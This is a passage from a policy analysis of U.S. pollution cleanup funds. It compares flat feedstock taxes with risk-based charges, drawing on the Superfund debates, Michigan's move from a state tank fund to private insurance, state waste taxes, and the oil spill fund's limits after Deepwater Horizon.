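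Fullerton and colleagues found that where pollution was not already taxed, a small tax on output did less than half as much good as a small tax on emissions. This result depends heavily on how easily companies can replace emissions with labor. If companies could not reduce emissions per unit of output, the two taxes would work equally well. The researchers assumed that when emissions became 1 percent more expensive relative to labor, companies would cut emissions per unit of labor by 1 percent. They acknowledged that they had little evidence for some of their assumptions.

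The comparison also leaves out the cost of measuring pollution, so it overstates how much a government would gain in practice. This omission matters even more for accidents, because a meter in a chimney can measure sulfur dioxide but not the chance that a tank will burst next year.

Sweden found a partial solution for nitrogen oxides from power plants. Plants without meters paid for an assumed level of emissions, which was higher than plants typically produced, so a clean plant could save money by installing a meter. A levy for accident risk could similarly start with a high standard rate and a discount for companies that prove they are careful.

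### Raising a fixed sum

In 1980 Congress mainly debated how much money to raise. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Executive Session* (1980), a staff member explained that the House had first decided roughly how much it needed and then used formulas to raise it from oil, petrochemicals and inorganic chemicals. One Senate bill would have raised $4.1 billion over six years, and a compromise that appeared the night before the meeting, $2.7 billion over five. The final law provided for $1.6 billion.

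There was also little time to design a complicated tax. The committee met on November 18 and had to report on the tax section by November 21. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complained that the chemical industry had apparently withdrawn its support for any bill that year, now that Ronald Reagan had won the presidential election. A short list of chemicals with fixed rates had clear advantages under those conditions, but the transcript does not show that anyone weighed it against charges for individual firms.

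### The waste-end tax

By 1984 many members of Congress wanted a broad waste-end tax, which companies could reduce by producing less hazardous waste. That August the House voted 323 to 33 to pass a bill with a tax on the land disposal of hazardous substances, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 831*, but the bill did not become law.

Carlson and Bausell compared four versions of the tax. The simplest had one rate for every ton of waste. The others had higher rates for more dangerous waste, riskier disposal methods, or both. For example, burying a ton of solvent in a landfill might cost more in tax than burning it in an incinerator. They expected the version with both adjustments to give companies the best incentives but be the hardest to run. It still would not have been fully risk-rated, since two landfills would owe the same tax on the same waste even if one had a much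 better lining.

In May 1985 the Senate Finance Committee decided to ask for a study of waste taxes instead of approving such a tax. The committee's report has the clearest contemporary account of why Congress kept taxing feedstocks.

One worry was that a waste tax might not provide steady revenue. In a Congressional Budget Office staff paper, *Hazardous Waste Generation, Management, and Expected Waste-End Tax Revenues*, Carol and Rubin (1985) compared a flat tax of $5 per metric ton with rates of $5 to $25 that depended on how companies managed the waste. The table gives their estimates in millions of 1983 dollars. The lower figures apply if companies reduce their waste, and the higher ones if they do not.

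| Year | Rates that vary by method | Flat rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $1,032–1,622 | $898–1,181 |
| 1988 | $698–1,247 | $876–1,199 |
| 1990 | $441–956 | $853–1,216 |

Revenue from the varying rates would fall by 41 to 57 percent in four years, while revenue from the flat rate would barely change. Much of the fall would be welcome, because companies would be switching to safer methods. But the Superfund had to clean up waste already in the ground, which would cost the same however careful companies became. The need for steady revenue was therefore a good reason to avoid the varying rates. Congress could have raised them as taxable waste fell, but companies that still produced waste would then have paid more and more to clean up old sites.

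The argument is weaker for the oil fund, which mainly pays for future spills. If a risk-rated oil tax made companies safer, it would raise less money, but the fund's expected spending would also fall.

The committee also doubted that existing records were good enough to support a waste tax. GAO (1984) found that waste taxes in three states had raised less than the states expected. None of the three had determined whether its tax had improved how companies managed waste. GAO thought a federal version would need better data on how much waste there was and where it went.

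The federal estimates were poor. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that companies pumped 67 million metric tons of liquid waste into underground wells in 1983. The EPA's estimate for 1981 was 32 million, and a later EPA survey for 1983 found 44 million. At $5 a ton, the difference between the two 1983 figures would be worth $115 million a year in tax. If the government did not know how much waste went into wells nationwide, it could not rate each company's chance of a leak. This reason has weakened, because the 1986 law required chemical producers to disclose much more about what each plant used and made.

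Another fear was that companies would dump waste illegally to avoid the tax, which would hurt those that reported honestly. Fullerton and colleagues agree that a tax on legal disposal could do more harm than good if enough waste ended up in unmonitored places. Carol and Rubin replied that new federal rules were already making legal disposal much more expensive. For waste banned from landfills, the rules were equivalent to an infinite tax. The government would have to catch illegal dumping anyway, and the same inspections could enforce the tax. This is a good answer on the cost of enforcement, but a tax on top of the rules would still make dumping more profitable.

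According to the committee's report, a waste tax might also be a heavy burden on some American exporters, whereas the feedstock tax was a small percentage of production costs. The committee wanted to protect recyclers too, so it proposed a tax exemption for recycled nickel, chromium and cobalt. Tax liability would therefore depend in a small way on a company's record. A company would lose the exemption if the EPA had named it as potentially responsible for a listed Superfund site, unless it was complying with all its cleanup orders.

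The committee's main new proposal was a tax of 0.08 percent on the sales of most manufacturers, with a credit for tax on the materials they bought. It would have raised about $5.4 billion of the $6.9 billion in taxes the committee wanted. Senator Bob Dole thought his colleagues "found it easy to vote" for a $7.5 billion program because a very small tax on many manufacturers would pay for most of it.

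The House bill had a tax on waste management instead. The conference report from the U.S. Congress, which reconciled the two bills, dropped both the waste tax and the manufacturers' tax. The tax on corporate income replaced them. Congress had spent two years discussing a tax closer to each company's risk than the feedstock tax, but the new tax it chose had almost nothing to do with risk.

### A flat price for unlimited liability

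The government already had one waste-end tax, the charge of $2.13 a ton for the Post-closure Liability Trust Fund. In exchange for the tax, the fund would eventually take over a disposal site owner's liability for the site under any law. The owner first had to follow the rules for its permit, close the site properly and monitor it for up to five years to show that a leak was unlikely.

The Senate Finance Committee described the tax as, in effect, a substitute for an insurance premium. Unlike most insurance premiums, it was charged at the same rate for every site, and the coverage had no limit. A landfill that took in 100,000 tons a year for 20 years would pay $4.26 million. Yandle's *Taxation, Political Action, and Superfund* (1989) puts the average cost of cleaning up a Superfund site at about $25 million in 1988. At that cost, the fund would have lost money if more than about one in six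 such landfills needed a cleanup, even before it paid anyone who had become ill.

The committee worried that claims from even a few leaks could use up the fund. It also thought owners would have less reason to build sites that lasted. In the model, a company that can hand over its liability behaves as though *A* were zero for any later accident. An owner who needed only five good years of monitoring would gain little from a lining that lasted fifty years.

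The tax did not match the coverage either. Owners of storage sites did not pay it, so an owner could store waste for years, convert the site to disposal just before closing it, and pass on the liability without paying the tax. Other owners might pay for years and never qualify for coverage because they did not receive a final permit.

By May 1985 the fund had not taken over any sites. The committee proposed ending both the tax and the fund, and Congress repealed them in the 1986 amendments. The committee's objections suggest that it expected liability to make companies careful, so a flat tax was much more dangerous when paying it released a company from that liability.

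### What economists added later

Economists have offered other reasons for the flat rates, and some of them are more convincing than those in the committee's report.

Carlson and Bausell emphasized how easy the feedstock tax was to collect. Only about 600 companies paid it, while nobody knew reliably how many companies produced hazardous waste. Ease of collection is a good practical reason to tax feedstocks, but collecting from so few companies also makes it harder to set rates by risk. A refinery owes the oil spill tax when it receives crude, yet the spill may come from a tanker or pipeline that another company runs. For the tax to follow the risk, the government would have to charge the shipper or the pipeline operator instead.

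They also pointed out that a different law governed new hazardous waste, while the Superfund dealt with waste that companies had already dumped. A flat levy does not weaken prevention at old sites, because no precaution today can prevent a leak from drums buried in 1950. This reasoning hardly applies to oil spills, and it did not cover every Superfund site either, because companies were still creating new ones in the 1980s. The Senate Finance Committee asked for its study of waste taxes partly because it feared that current disposal would add to the Superfund's future costs.

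The ideal charge in the model, *p*(*x*)(*H* − *A*), is zero for a company that can pay for all the harm it might cause, because liability already encourages that company to take precautions. Perfect risk rating would therefore exempt many of the large companies that now pay most of the feedstock tax, and charge small haulers and metal-plating shops a great deal. Those small businesses do not have billions of dollars to contribute, so a fund that needs a lot of money has to collect it from larger companies.

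Yandle argues, more cynically, that Congress accepted rates unrelated to a company's record because it wanted revenue and a popular program. The 1980 act called for a list of at least 400 cleanup sites, about one per congressional district, including each state's worst site regardless of how it compared with sites elsewhere. Yandle also cites research showing that tax payments were highest in the Southwest, while Superfund spending was highest in the Northeast.

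This pattern is weak evidence about politicians' motives. The petrochemical industry is concentrated in the Southwest, and the Northeast has many old factories, so a fund that taxed current production to clean up old waste would probably have moved money from the Southwest to the Northeast anyway. Yandle admits that the Superfund is only one case.

Lobbying probably made complicated rates less attractive. Carlson and Bausell expected companies to go to court over how the government classified their waste. Individual rates would also give each company a reason to fight over its own. But flat rates did not prevent lobbying. By 1985 Congress had exempted chemicals for fertilizer, chemicals from coal, and petrochemicals used in motor fuel. The witness list for a Senate Finance Committee hearing on the Superfund in the 98th Congress (1983–1984) shows William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, under the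 oil company Atlantic Richfield.

### The vaccine taxes

Congress has also tried rates that varied with risk and then abandoned them. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Since 1988, an excise tax on each dose has gone into its trust fund. The original rates reflected estimates of how often each vaccine caused injuries and how serious those injuries were.

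In the Taxpayer Relief Act of 1997, Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine prevents. A vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella now carries a tax of $2.25.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose from 1988 | Tax per dose since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
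| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | $1.50 |

The highest rate in the table used to be 76 times the lowest and is now three times the lowest. The new rates are easy to apply, and Congress can add vaccines, as it did with three in 1997, without a new estimate of their risk. But the rates depend on the number of diseases a vaccine prevents, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The tax on the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine rose 25-fold without a matching increase in the vaccine's risk.

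Even the old rates depended on the type of vaccine, not the manufacturer, so a company could not lower its tax by running a cleaner factory. The program also shields manufacturers from most lawsuits. The pressure to be careful therefore comes mainly from federal regulators, who license each vaccine and inspect the factories.

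## What flat and risk-based charges do to prevention

The best evidence on how flat and risk-based charges affect safety comes from gas stations. Most store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks rust and leak into the groundwater. In some states, a public fund pays for the cleanup and charges owners about the same for every tank. In others, owners must buy private insurance, which costs much more for an old steel tank than for a new fiberglass one.

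### The state tank funds

Many gas stations are small businesses that could not pay for a bad leak, because the cleanup can cost more than the station will ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 therefore require tank owners to show that they could pay, usually with at least $1 million of coverage per leak. Insurance was scarce and expensive, so states set up funds that owners could use instead. According to EPA's *Status of State Fund Programs*, 43 states did this, and their funds spent more than $5 billion on cleanups in ten years. GAO's *Leaking Underground Storage Tanks* compares the funds to insurance, though they also pay for leaks from tanks that have no viable owner.

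According to Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, a typical fund got most of its money from a tax of about 1 cent a gallon on motor fuel. Owners also paid a fee of about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age, material or history of leaks. Some funds could refuse to pay for owners who had broken the safety rules, but an EPA official told the researchers that funds did not always use this power. Owners and legislators tended to see the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have delayed the cleanup.

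### Michigan's switch to private insurance

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Indiana's stayed solvent, but claims had bankrupted the other two by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund. Michigan's public opposed a higher gasoline tax, so the legislature closed the fund to new claims, and owners needed private insurance from July 1995.

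The insurers based their premiums on risk. In 1997 one of them asked $1,320 a year to cover a station with three new fiberglass tanks and $5,610 for a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975. Another refused to cover the older station. In a state with a typical fund, either station would have paid about $300.

Yin and colleagues used records of about 236,000 tanks in the three states to compare leaks before and after Michigan's switch. They left out 1995 because Michigan switched mid-year. The rates in the table are based on all sites that had a working tank at any time since 1986, so closing a leaky site lowers the rate.

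| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–1994 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so this comes to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million.

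This estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with a higher rate and had further to fall. If its rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois or Indiana, it would have reached 3.3 to 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. In that case the switch prevented about 1,600 to 2,000 leaks and saved $200 million to $250 million. The leak rate was still about a quarter lower than it would have been without the switch, so the switch looks worthwhile under either assumption.

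Researchers who study insurance often cannot tell whether coverage makes people careless or careless people buy more coverage. That is much less of a problem here, because owners did not choose between the two systems. The state funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used them, and after mid-1995 no owner in Michigan could use one.

### How owners prevented leaks

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the period. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 sites in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The Michigan sites also removed 16 percent of their tanks, while the number in Illinois and Indiana hardly changed. The number of tanks more than 20 years old at these sites stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois and 15 percent in Indiana.

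The other half came from sites that closed. Michigan and Illinois lost almost the same share of their sites, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked much more often.

Risk-based premiums gave owners a reason to replace tanks early. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year sooner. Yin and colleagues estimated that moving a $100,000 project up by a year would cost the owner about $2,700. Under a flat fee, the owner would have had the same cost and saved nothing.

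The Michigan figures measure the combined effect of risk-based pricing and other changes. Private insurance typically cost a station $1,000 to $3,000 a year more than the fund had, and even a flat increase might have persuaded owners to remove tanks they hardly used. Insurers also encouraged owners to hire particular firms for leak detection and maintenance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists both monitoring and individual pricing among the tools that insurers use against carelessness.

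### How far to trust the comparison

The study counts leaks that someone reported or discovered, so hidden leaks could distort its results. An owner with private insurance had a reason not to report a leak, since doing so raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent at one major insurer. But failing to report a leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day, and the state required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank. Buyers also normally tested a site before buying it. North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality notes that upgrades often uncover new leaks. Michigan's owners replaced more old tanks, which would have tended to raise the number of recorded leaks there.

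The timing of reports may be a bigger problem. An owner in Michigan who suspected an old leak had good reason to look for it before the fund closed. This would have moved some reports from the later period to the earlier one and made the switch look more effective than it was. Leaving out 1995 removes part of this effect, but the legislature had voted in 1994 to close the fund.

Federal rules also complicate the comparison, because existing tanks needed protection against corrosion by December 1998. The number of working sites in Illinois dropped abruptly in 1999, but Michigan had no such drop because most of its outdated sites had already closed or upgraded. Some of the benefit of private insurance therefore came from owners doing earlier what the federal government was about to require. Michigan's tanks were also older, with a median age of 14 years in 1990 compared with 11 in Illinois,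 so the deadline may have made more difference in Michigan. Still, Michigan's leak rate stayed below Illinois's in most years through 2003.

The study's biggest weakness is that only one state, Michigan, switched. The margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for another change that affected all of Michigan at about the same time. The researchers asked others to repeat the study in the nine states that closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, but nobody appears to have done so. Repeating it would still be useful, since the EPA (2024) expects about three-quarters of the country's 530,000 regulated tank systems to be at least 30 years old by 2032.

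Fuel tanks are also unusually easy to insure. Michigan had more than 600 leaks a year even after the switch, so insurers could learn which tanks were likely to leak. The average cleanup cost far less than the $1 million of required coverage. Insurers have much less data on disasters like Deepwater Horizon, and the Michigan study cannot show whether risk-based premiums would help prevent one.

### State taxes on hazardous waste

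Congress rejected a broad waste-end tax, but 31 states taxed hazardous waste in 1990, according to *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1996). Sigman studied factories that clean metal parts with chlorinated solvents, which are toxic and common at Superfund sites. Reports that the factories filed with the EPA between 1987 and 1990 suggested that the taxes reduced waste only a little. But factories in states with higher taxes on burying waste were more likely to have it treated instead.

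*The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1992), an earlier version of the paper, explains why the two effects differed. In 1987 the tax on burning waste averaged $5 a ton, less than 1 percent of the cost of about $670, while the tax on burying it averaged $13 a ton, about 10 percent of the cost. Her estimates imply that the taxes reduced total solvent waste by between 2 and 8 percent, depending on the method. Among small producers, which could still legally bury solvents until late 1988, the taxes cut shipments to landfills by about a third.

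Both estimates are shaky. For such a small tax to reduce total waste by even 5 percent, factories would have to be extremely sensitive to price. Sigman estimated that a 1 percent increase in the cost of burning waste would reduce the amount burned by roughly 4 to 7 percent, but several of these figures were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The landfill result depends on treating California as a special case. Factories there used landfills heavily even though the state had the highest tax on burying waste.

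Shelby Gerking repeated the analysis with data from 1988 to 2004 in a chapter of *Fiscal Decentralization and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2008). He found that the taxes had no effect on how much solvent waste factories produced or disposed of, even from 1988 to 1990 alone. By 2004 many factories had switched to water-based cleaners or were reusing their solvents, so they may have had less reason to respond to a tax, but that does not explain the different result for the early years. It is therefore doubtful that the taxes reduced total waste, and the evidence on landfills is only somewhat better.

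### Waste that goes elsewhere

A state tax can also move waste without reducing it. Only 35 percent of the solvent waste in Sigman's data stayed in the state that produced it. *NIMBY Taxes Matter* (Levinson 1997), an analysis of shipments between states, found that the taxes significantly discouraged firms from sending waste across state lines. The states imposing the taxes had a lot of disposal capacity and received a lot of outside waste, so the taxes spread disposal more widely across the country.

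Spreading out the waste is not necessarily an improvement. Levinson (2011), in *Interstate Hazardous Waste Shipments and Disposal Taxes*, shows that local taxes can be inefficient. In Gerking's version of the theory, a state gains by charging outsiders more than the harm their waste does:

best price for outside waste = harm per ton ÷ (1 − 1/*e*)

Here *e* is the percentage by which imports of waste fall when the price of disposal rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 3 and a ton of waste does $100 of harm, the state does best by charging outsiders $150 a ton. It also has a reason to undercharge its own factories, because some of their waste will end up elsewhere. The Supreme Court limited this kind of discrimination in 1992, when it struck down Alabama's extra charge of $72 a ton on waste from other states.

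A federal tax would avoid this problem, since a factory could not escape it by sending waste to another state. Businesses could still dump waste illegally, however. Sigman describes a New York police operation in which officers posed as illegal dumpers and charged businesses an average of $40 a drum, when legal disposal cost an average of $568. Given that gap, a tax of $5 a ton would hardly affect illegal dumping, because it adds less than $2 a drum, though a much higher tax might.

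There is little systematic evidence on how waste taxes affect dumping. Mazzanti, Nicolli and Zoli found that Italian provinces with a stronger commitment to financial incentives in waste policy tended to have more illegal disposal. Enforcement deterred illegal disposal only once enforcement reached a fairly high level. The feedstock tax has the advantage that a chemical producer owes it before any waste exists, so the producer cannot avoid it by dumping.

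Sigman (2003), in *Taxing Hazardous Waste*, concluded that the state taxes as a whole had changed how firms managed waste but may not have made society better off.

### No direct test of the federal taxes

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the Superfund taxes or the oil spill tax changed the number of releases or spills, even by comparing years when the taxes were in force with years when they had lapsed.

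Any effect of a flat tax on accidents would be very hard to detect. The tax can prevent them only by reducing output. Suppose it adds 1 percent to the price of a chemical and buyers respond by purchasing 0.5 percent less. If the industry had 1,000 accidental releases a year, it would then have about 995. But chance alone would typically change the total by about 32 from year to year. A researcher would need roughly 300 years of data from before the tax and another 300 from after it to be reasonably sure of seeing the difference. The oil taxes are an even smaller share of the price.

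A researcher would also struggle to find a comparison group, because the taxes start and stop on the same day across the country. Other laws also changed around the time each tax began. The feedstock tax arrived together with Superfund liability, and the oil spill tax only months before the Oil Pollution Act.

Xylene might offer a better test, because Congress cut its unusually high feedstock rate by about half in the early 1990s and left the rates on most other chemicals unchanged. Researchers could compare releases of xylene with releases of similar chemicals before and after the cut. But the expected change would be small, so finding no difference would not prove that the tax had no effect.

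### When firms stay liable for their own accidents

A state tank fund pays for a tank owner's own leak, but a chemical company that pays the Superfund feedstock tax still has to clean up its own contamination.

Suppose a gas station has a 6.5 percent chance each year of a leak that costs $125,000 to clean up, so its expected cleanup cost is about $8,100 a year. New equipment would halve the chance of a leak. The table shows how much the owner would save each year by installing it, ignoring deductibles, fines and the cost of the equipment.

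| Who pays for the leak | Owner's saving per year |
|---|---|
| A fund that charges a flat fee | Nothing |
| A solvent owner, who also pays a flat tax | About $4,060 |
| An owner with only $20,000, who also pays a flat tax | $650 |
| An insurer that charges exactly by risk | About $4,060 |

The Michigan study, which compares the fund with the insurer, is good evidence that covering a firm's accidents at a flat price leads to more of them. It does not show that a flat tax makes a firm careless if the firm can pay its debts. Gerking cites two studies in which producers of solvent waste responded to the liability they might face if a disposal site was later added to the Superfund program.

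The oil fund is partly like the tank funds, because it can reimburse a company for the costs of its own spill that exceed the liability cap. Flat charges are more likely to be a problem for the oil fund, although nobody has measured the effect.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can restore the incentive to prevent leaks when small firms could escape their debts through bankruptcy. The government would probably have to make insurance compulsory, because a fair premium would be about $8,100 a year for the owner with only $20,000, whose expected loss without insurance is $1,300.

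States have also tried arrangements that fall between a fund with flat charges and ordinary private insurance. According to the Maine Legislature (1998), Maine's tank fund based each owner's deductible on how well the tank met design and monitoring standards. Washington sold cheap reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to companies that covered tanks, and required them to pass the discount on to owners. Yin and colleagues did not know whether this prevented leaks as well as Michigan's system did.

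A cleanup fund can raise money with a flat charge without weakening prevention, as long as firms remain liable for the harm they cause and can pay for it. For firms that cannot pay, prevention requires another measure, such as compulsory insurance or direct safety rules.

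## Whether a prepaid fund can cover a catastrophe

When a polluter does not pay for a spill, a cleanup fund can supply cash immediately, pay in place of spillers who are bankrupt or unknown, and insure the public against the largest losses. The oil fund now supplies cash well, and it has had enough money for ordinary unpaid spills. But it could cover only a small part of the cost of a disaster like Deepwater Horizon if the companies responsible could not pay.

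### The limits on spending

The most important restriction is the per-incident cap, which limits what the fund may spend on one spill. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress created the cap to keep a single spill from using up the fund.

| Limit | During the 2010 spill | Since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on one spill | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Part of that total available for natural resource damage | $500 million | $750 million |
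| Emergency money for federal responders | $50 million a year, plus an advance of up to $100 million | $50 million a year, plus repeated advances of up to $100 million each, within the cap |

The Congressional Research Service still gives $150 million as the yearly maximum for emergency spending, which was the limit under the old rule. The new rule is in Title 33 of the U.S. Code.

The cap has never been high enough to cover a spill like the Exxon Valdez, which led to the 1990 law. That spill cost $3 billion, but Congress set the cap at $1 billion. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1990 and 2022, so a cap adjusted for inflation would have been about $2.2 billion by 2022.

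Another rule reserves the fund's last $30 million for cleanup, so that money cannot be used to pay for damages, according to the text of the law in Tax Notes.

The fund also has to pay some of the spill costs of solvent companies, because the law limits their liability. In 2010 an offshore well operator was liable for all cleanup costs but for no more than $75 million in damages. If a spill caused $100 million in damages, the operator could pay everyone in full and then claim $25 million from the fund.

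For ships, a single liability limit covers both cleanup and damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* gives a limit of $190 million for a double-hulled tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez. If that tanker caused a $2 billion spill, the owner's liability would leave $1.81 billion uncovered. The fund could pay $1.5 billion of this under today's cap, and the remaining $310 million would have no obvious source.

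### Ordinary spills

GAO identified 51 spills from vessels between 1990 and 2006 that cost at least $1 million each. Together they cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion, and the responsible parties paid about three-quarters of that. Ten of the spills cost more than the vessel's liability limit, which led to about $252 million in claims on the fund.

These amounts are small compared with the fund's recent balance of $9.6 billion, which is more than eight times the total cost of all 51 spills, before adjusting for inflation. A barge operator's bankruptcy therefore poses little threat to the fund.

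The fund faced some of the claims because liability limits were too low. Fifteen of the 51 spills involved tank barges. These spills cost an average of $23 million each, while the average limit for the barges was $10.3 million. GAO estimated that the fund would have faced $39 million less in claims if the government had raised the limits with inflation, as the law required.

After its tax had lapsed for several years, the fund held less than $1 billion from fiscal 2003 to 2007, so it could not have paid for even one spill up to the cap.

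### Emergency money in 2010

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The well leaked for about twelve weeks and released more than 100 million gallons of oil.

Federal responders began using the fund's emergency money in early May, and by June 1 they had committed $93 million. On June 4 the Department of Homeland Security (2010) warned Congress that the money would not sustain the response for more than two weeks. After that, the official in charge would not have been able to commit enough money for other agencies' work, such as moving floating barriers from Alaska to Louisiana and checking that Gulf seafood was safe. The department also warned that the country might not be able to respond to a new spill elsewhere.

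The fund held $1.6 billion at the time, but responders could use only $150 million of it without new permission from Congress. They had used $114 million by June 10, when the House debated the problem (Congressional Record, *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*, 2010). Spending had risen by $21 million in nine days, and at that rate the remaining $36 million would have lasted about two more weeks.

The Coast Guard had billed BP for $69 million, and House members did not yet know of any payment. Prompt payment would not have solved the problem, because BP's money went into the main part of the fund, not the emergency account.

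Congress acted just in time. On June 15, eight weeks after the explosion, a new law let the Coast Guard take repeated advances of up to $100 million each (U.S. Congress, 2010). The CBO, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, noted that this made up to $850 million more available. The change applied only to Deepwater Horizon until Congress extended it to other spills in 2022.

The spending rules caused the 2010 shortage, since the fund had more than ten times as much money as responders were allowed to use. The new rules make a similar shortage in the first weeks of a spill much less likely.

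The fund was a slower source of money for people who had lost income, because they had to claim from BP first. According to GAO's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011), the Coast Guard office that runs the fund had received 901 claims by the end of May 2011. It had finished with 570 and paid none, because it had denied them or the claimants had withdrawn them. By then, the claims facility that BP financed had paid $4.2 billion.

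### Why the fund stayed below its cap

BP and the other responsible parties eventually paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. They paid it directly, so it did not count toward the cap.

The fund's own spending counts toward its $1 billion limit even if the polluter pays it back. By May 31, 2011, the fund had used $626.1 million of that limit, although BP had paid every Coast Guard invoice it had received, a total of $711 million. If its spending had reached the limit, the fund would have had to stop paying agencies and claimants. The agencies would have had to take money from their other work or ask Congress for more.

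GAO suggested that only spending polluters had not repaid should count toward the cap. Congress raised the cap in 2022 but does not appear to have made this change, since the law still limits the total amount the fund pays out.

BP's willingness to pay also mattered. The company paid damages far above the $75 million limit without waiting for a court to decide whether the limit applied. After talks with the Obama administration, it agreed to put $20 billion into a trust, mainly for claims. Even BP spread the payments out, contributing $3 billion in August 2010 and the rest in installments through 2013.

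### If the companies could not have paid

BP put the cost of the response at about $1.25 billion by June 7, 2010. If a small company had caused the same spill and gone bankrupt immediately, leaving the fund to pay those bills, the fund would have reached the $1 billion cap in less than seven weeks, with the well still leaking. At the same average daily cost, today's cap would have lasted about eight weeks.

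The table compares the money that might have been available with the final cost of $67 billion.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $67 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The most an offshore operator had to prove it could pay in 2010 | $150 million | 0.2% |
| Per-incident cap in 2010 | $1 billion | 1.5% |
| Per-incident cap today | $1.5 billion | 2.2% |
| The fund's whole balance at the end of fiscal 2024 | $9.6 billion | 14.3% |

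Congress could remove the cap in an emergency, but as the last row shows, the fund would still be far too small.

Some of the $67 billion was probably penalties, which a fund would not need to replace. A national commission on the spill thought that Clean Water Act penalties could reach about $21 billion. Subtracting that amount leaves $46 billion, of which today's cap would cover only 3.3 percent. The fund can also now spend only $750 million on natural resource damage, while the commission estimated that restoring the Gulf would cost $15 billion to $20 billion.

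The bankrupt company might have had partners that could pay. Two of BP's partners in the well, Anadarko and MOEX, together paid BP about $5.1 billion to settle its claims. That is more than three times the current cap, so joint liability could be worth more than the fund after a very large spill. But the money arrived in 2011, much too late for the emergency response.

The Coast Guard office that runs the fund would also have struggled to process the claims. It normally received fewer than 300 a year, while BP's claims facility had received about 680,000 by February 2011. The office brought in contractors and reservists in 2010, but it would have needed a much larger operation to replace BP's.

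The federal government does not have to make up the difference, because the law, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, limits its liability for claims to the amount in the fund. People with unpaid losses could try state law or a state's own spill fund, and Congress could vote to help them. The president could also declare a disaster and release general relief money, which paid for federal cleanup of the oil that Hurricanes Katrina and Rita spilled in 2005. But according to the Congressional Research Service, no president had done this for a spill caused only by people as of 2019.

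### How long the tax would take

At 9 cents a barrel, the oil spill tax raised roughly $500 million a year. Ignoring interest and the money already in the fund, it would take 134 years to raise $67 billion:

$67 billion ÷ $0.5 billion a year = 134 years

Counting the existing $9.6 billion reduces this to 115 years. Interest also helps. If the fund starts with a balance of *B*, collects *R* a year and earns interest at a rate of *r*, then after *n* years it holds:

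*B*(1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *R*[(1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1] ÷ *r*

If the fund earned interest 1 percent above inflation, it would reach $67 billion in about 68 years, assuming that its other income covers all its ordinary spending and that Congress raises the tax with inflation. The target is in 2018 dollars, so a similar spill today would cost more.

The wait is long mainly because the tax is low. To reach $67 billion in ten years without interest, the fund would have to grow by $5.74 billion a year. That would take a tax of about $1.03 a barrel, or 2.5 cents a gallon. Drivers might hardly notice this among ordinary changes in the price of gasoline, so Congress could build a fund large enough for a catastrophe.

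### Whether to accept the limit

The best argument for a smaller fund is that catastrophic spills in American waters are rare, and the polluter may be able to pay. Suppose a $67 billion spill occurs once every 50 years, and the companies responsible can pay nothing in one case out of five. The expected unpaid cost is $268 million a year, about half of what the tax raised. These odds are only illustrative, but they show that a tax can raise enough on average and still leave the fund far too small if the disaster comes early.

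Saving the full amount in advance would also be expensive. If those who pay the tax could earn 7 percent on the money, compared with the fund's recent 3.8 percent, holding $67 billion would cost them about $2.1 billion a year in lost returns. In 2019 Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska proposed suspending the tax whenever the balance rose above $7 billion. A fund of that size could cover several ordinary disasters but not another Deepwater Horizon.

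The government could instead borrow the money after a catastrophe and tax oil to repay it. Repaying $67 billion over 20 years would require a tax of about 60 cents a barrel, before interest. The plan's main weakness is that Congress would have to pass the tax and then keep it in place, and it has already let the oil spill tax expire four times.

The argument against accepting the limit is that somebody has to bear the rest of the loss. If a bankrupt company caused the spill, fishing businesses, hotels and coastal states would bear it unless taxpayers rescued them. Companies that expect the government to step in can also become less careful, because they have less to lose from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this "charity hazard."

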